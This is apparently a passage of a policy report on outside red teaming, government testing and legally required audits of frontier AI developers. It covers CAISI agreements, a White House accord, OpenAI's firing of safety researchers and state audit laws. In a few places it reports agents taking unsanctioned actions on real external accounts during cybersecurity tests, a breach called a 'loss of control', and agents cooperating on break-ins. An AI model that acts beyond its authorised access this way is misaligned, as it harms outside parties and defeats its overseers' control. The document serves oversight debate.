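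OpenAI did much more than the minimum for GPT-4o, released in May 2024. In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which developers describe their own practices, OpenAI reports working with more than 100 outside red teamers from 29 countries who together spoke 45 languages. They had access to various snapshots of the model for several months before the release.

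**Government testing.** In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first testing agreements with the US government institute now called CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) suggest that it followed through. It said it gave the US institute early versions of o3 to test for cyber and biological capabilities, and gave the UK institute early access for tests that included cyber and chemical capabilities.

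On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. But the announcement describes "voluntary product improvements" and doesn't mention any power to delay a release.

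The UK institute has published findings that its partners would not have welcomed. According to an earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the institute revealed on 4 August 2026 that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real external accounts and services during its cybersecurity tests.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reports that developers can choose whether to take part. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month would still be a large improvement on the four working days SecureBio had with Astra.

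The public couldn't check how the process would work. On 9 September, 14 weeks after the order, an advocacy coalition was still asking the president to publish the framework behind it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

**The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

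- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Neither outlet mentions a deadline or a duty to publish the auditor's findings. A signatory could break the promise without outsiders noticing. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 promise, are not among the six signatories.

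OpenAI's record since then is mixed. On 9 October it promised details of its outside assessors "in the coming weeks", and it named four on 16 November, 48 days after signing the accord. But their access still falls short of what Sam Altman pledged on 12 September. thezvi noted that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the pledge, and hoped the pilot would be a step towards meeting it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

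Outside evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described publicly, and that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI did not link the firings to METR.

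The researchers each describe a different reason for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier.

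The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. OpenAI opened a leak investigation after a news site published a story about Astra's design on 1 September. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on the app Signal to talk to an outside researcher. That researcher had also helped METR analyse the logs of the breach. The researcher denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and the three deny sharing any with anyone outside the company. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself.

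Outsiders can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI hasn't specified what information the three mishandled. OpenAI could be right that they broke rules protecting legitimate secrets, but the effect on auditing doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and employees who don't know what they're allowed to share have good reason to tell an auditor as little as possible.

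The three also wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies, warning that the company might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which was one of the four assessors it named in November.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this. In October it announced that METR would get "employee-like access", and it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. A written list lets the company keep secrets while showing employees in advance what they may discuss.

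### Which duties are binding

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires on testing or audits | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | Evaluation of models that pose systemic risk, including adversarial testing | Whether to use outsiders |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published 10 July 2025 | Independent outside evaluators, with two exemptions | Whether to sign, and how much risk is acceptable |
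| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework and reports on new models | Whether to use outsiders |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | Whether to use outsiders |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An independent audit every year | The contents of the framework, and the choice of auditor |

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance with them, and regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on outside evaluators. Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026 but must still obey the Act.

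Signatories can skip the outside evaluation if a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if they can't appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could be important because the field has only a few dozen organisations. Signatories send their full reports, including any from outside evaluators, to the EU's AI Office. They have to publish only summaries, and only when a model may pose more risk than comparable ones already on the market.

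The three state laws have a similar structure. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of their requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model. It must also send the state its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. Because the computing threshold does not measure a model's abilities, a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with fewer operations could fall outside these laws.

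California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) add in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that a developer's report on a new model must summarise how involved outside evaluators were. A developer that used none could say so and still comply.

### What an Illinois audit will involve

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

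Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the conditions for an audit. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's signed report must address whether the developer substantially complied with the law, how the developer controls risk internally, how the auditor conducted the audit, and any conflicts of interest.

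The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but can set security and confidentiality rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. If the developer doesn't commission the audit, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

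The audit mainly checks whether a developer follows its own framework. If a framework promises 40 hours of expert red teaming before each release, an auditor could inspect the timesheets to confirm that the work was done. The auditor could also recommend more red teaming, but a developer that kept an inadequate promise might still have complied. Such an audit is an advance over relying on the company's word, but it does not establish that the model is safe.

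An annual audit will often arrive late. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Astra in September, so a yearly report could easily appear after customers have moved on to another model.

The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. Other governments may follow. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. But the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers, and Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit requirement may make the Illinois law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's or New York's. If Illinois agrees to let a federal regime replace its requirements, it will insist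 that the regime include independent audits too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already form a common model.

Illinois also prohibits retaliation against employees who handle safety incidents and report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. That might not protect someone in Korbak's position, because an employee who answers an auditor's routine questions isn't necessarily reporting a violation or such a danger.

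### The case for voluntary audits

Voluntary arrangements can start quickly. OpenAI had four assessors under contract within seven weeks of the accord, while the Illinois audit requirement takes effect almost 18 months after the governor signed the law.

Evaluators can also change their methods without waiting for new legislation. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less reliable as tests expand from one model to many agents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of a test. A law that fixed the required tests in 2023 would probably have specified conversations with a chatbot, and developers could have passed those tests while their agents were learning to cooperate on break-ins.

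Audits also raise a serious secrecy concern, because every auditor who learns a company's secrets is another person whom a rival or a foreign government might target. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for an AI venture.

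However, the accused man was an employee, and former staff complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects. Tighter internal security would probably protect more secrets than keeping out a few auditors. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms.

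A company that wants help may offer more than a law would demand. For example, developers already give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards. If the law set a minimum, their lawyers might treat it as all they should offer. A sudden mandate could also create more work than good auditors can handle. Brundage and colleagues favour auditing but worry that it could become a checkbox exercise.

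### The case for mandatory audits

Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that evaluators won't get more bargaining power without laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. An evaluator with a legal right to 20 working days wouldn't have to choose between accepting four and getting none.

Mandates would also put competitors on equal terms. A developer that delays a release for an audit may lose customers to one that doesn't, so even a company that believes in auditing has a reason to keep the audit short. If every large developer had to wait, none would lose customers to the others by waiting. Voluntary promises can't achieve this if some companies don't make them.

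The third argument is that common rules would make results comparable. Under the accord, each company can choose its own auditor and methods, so a buyer or regulator will struggle to tell whether a better report reflects a safer company or an easier audit. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. The Illinois law will help only a little, since auditors will assess each developer largely against a framework that the developer wrote.

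Lawsuits are another way to hold developers accountable, but they usually come after the damage is done. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face breach. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The best arguments for voluntary audits mostly concern methods, and those for mandates mostly concern access and terms. A law could therefore guarantee evaluators a minimum number of working days, the right versions of the model and the freedom to publish unfavourable findings, while still letting them choose the tests. Illinois has legislated for access to documents and financial independence, but Morrison Foerster's summary of the law lists no minimum time for the audit and no requirement that the auditor test a model.
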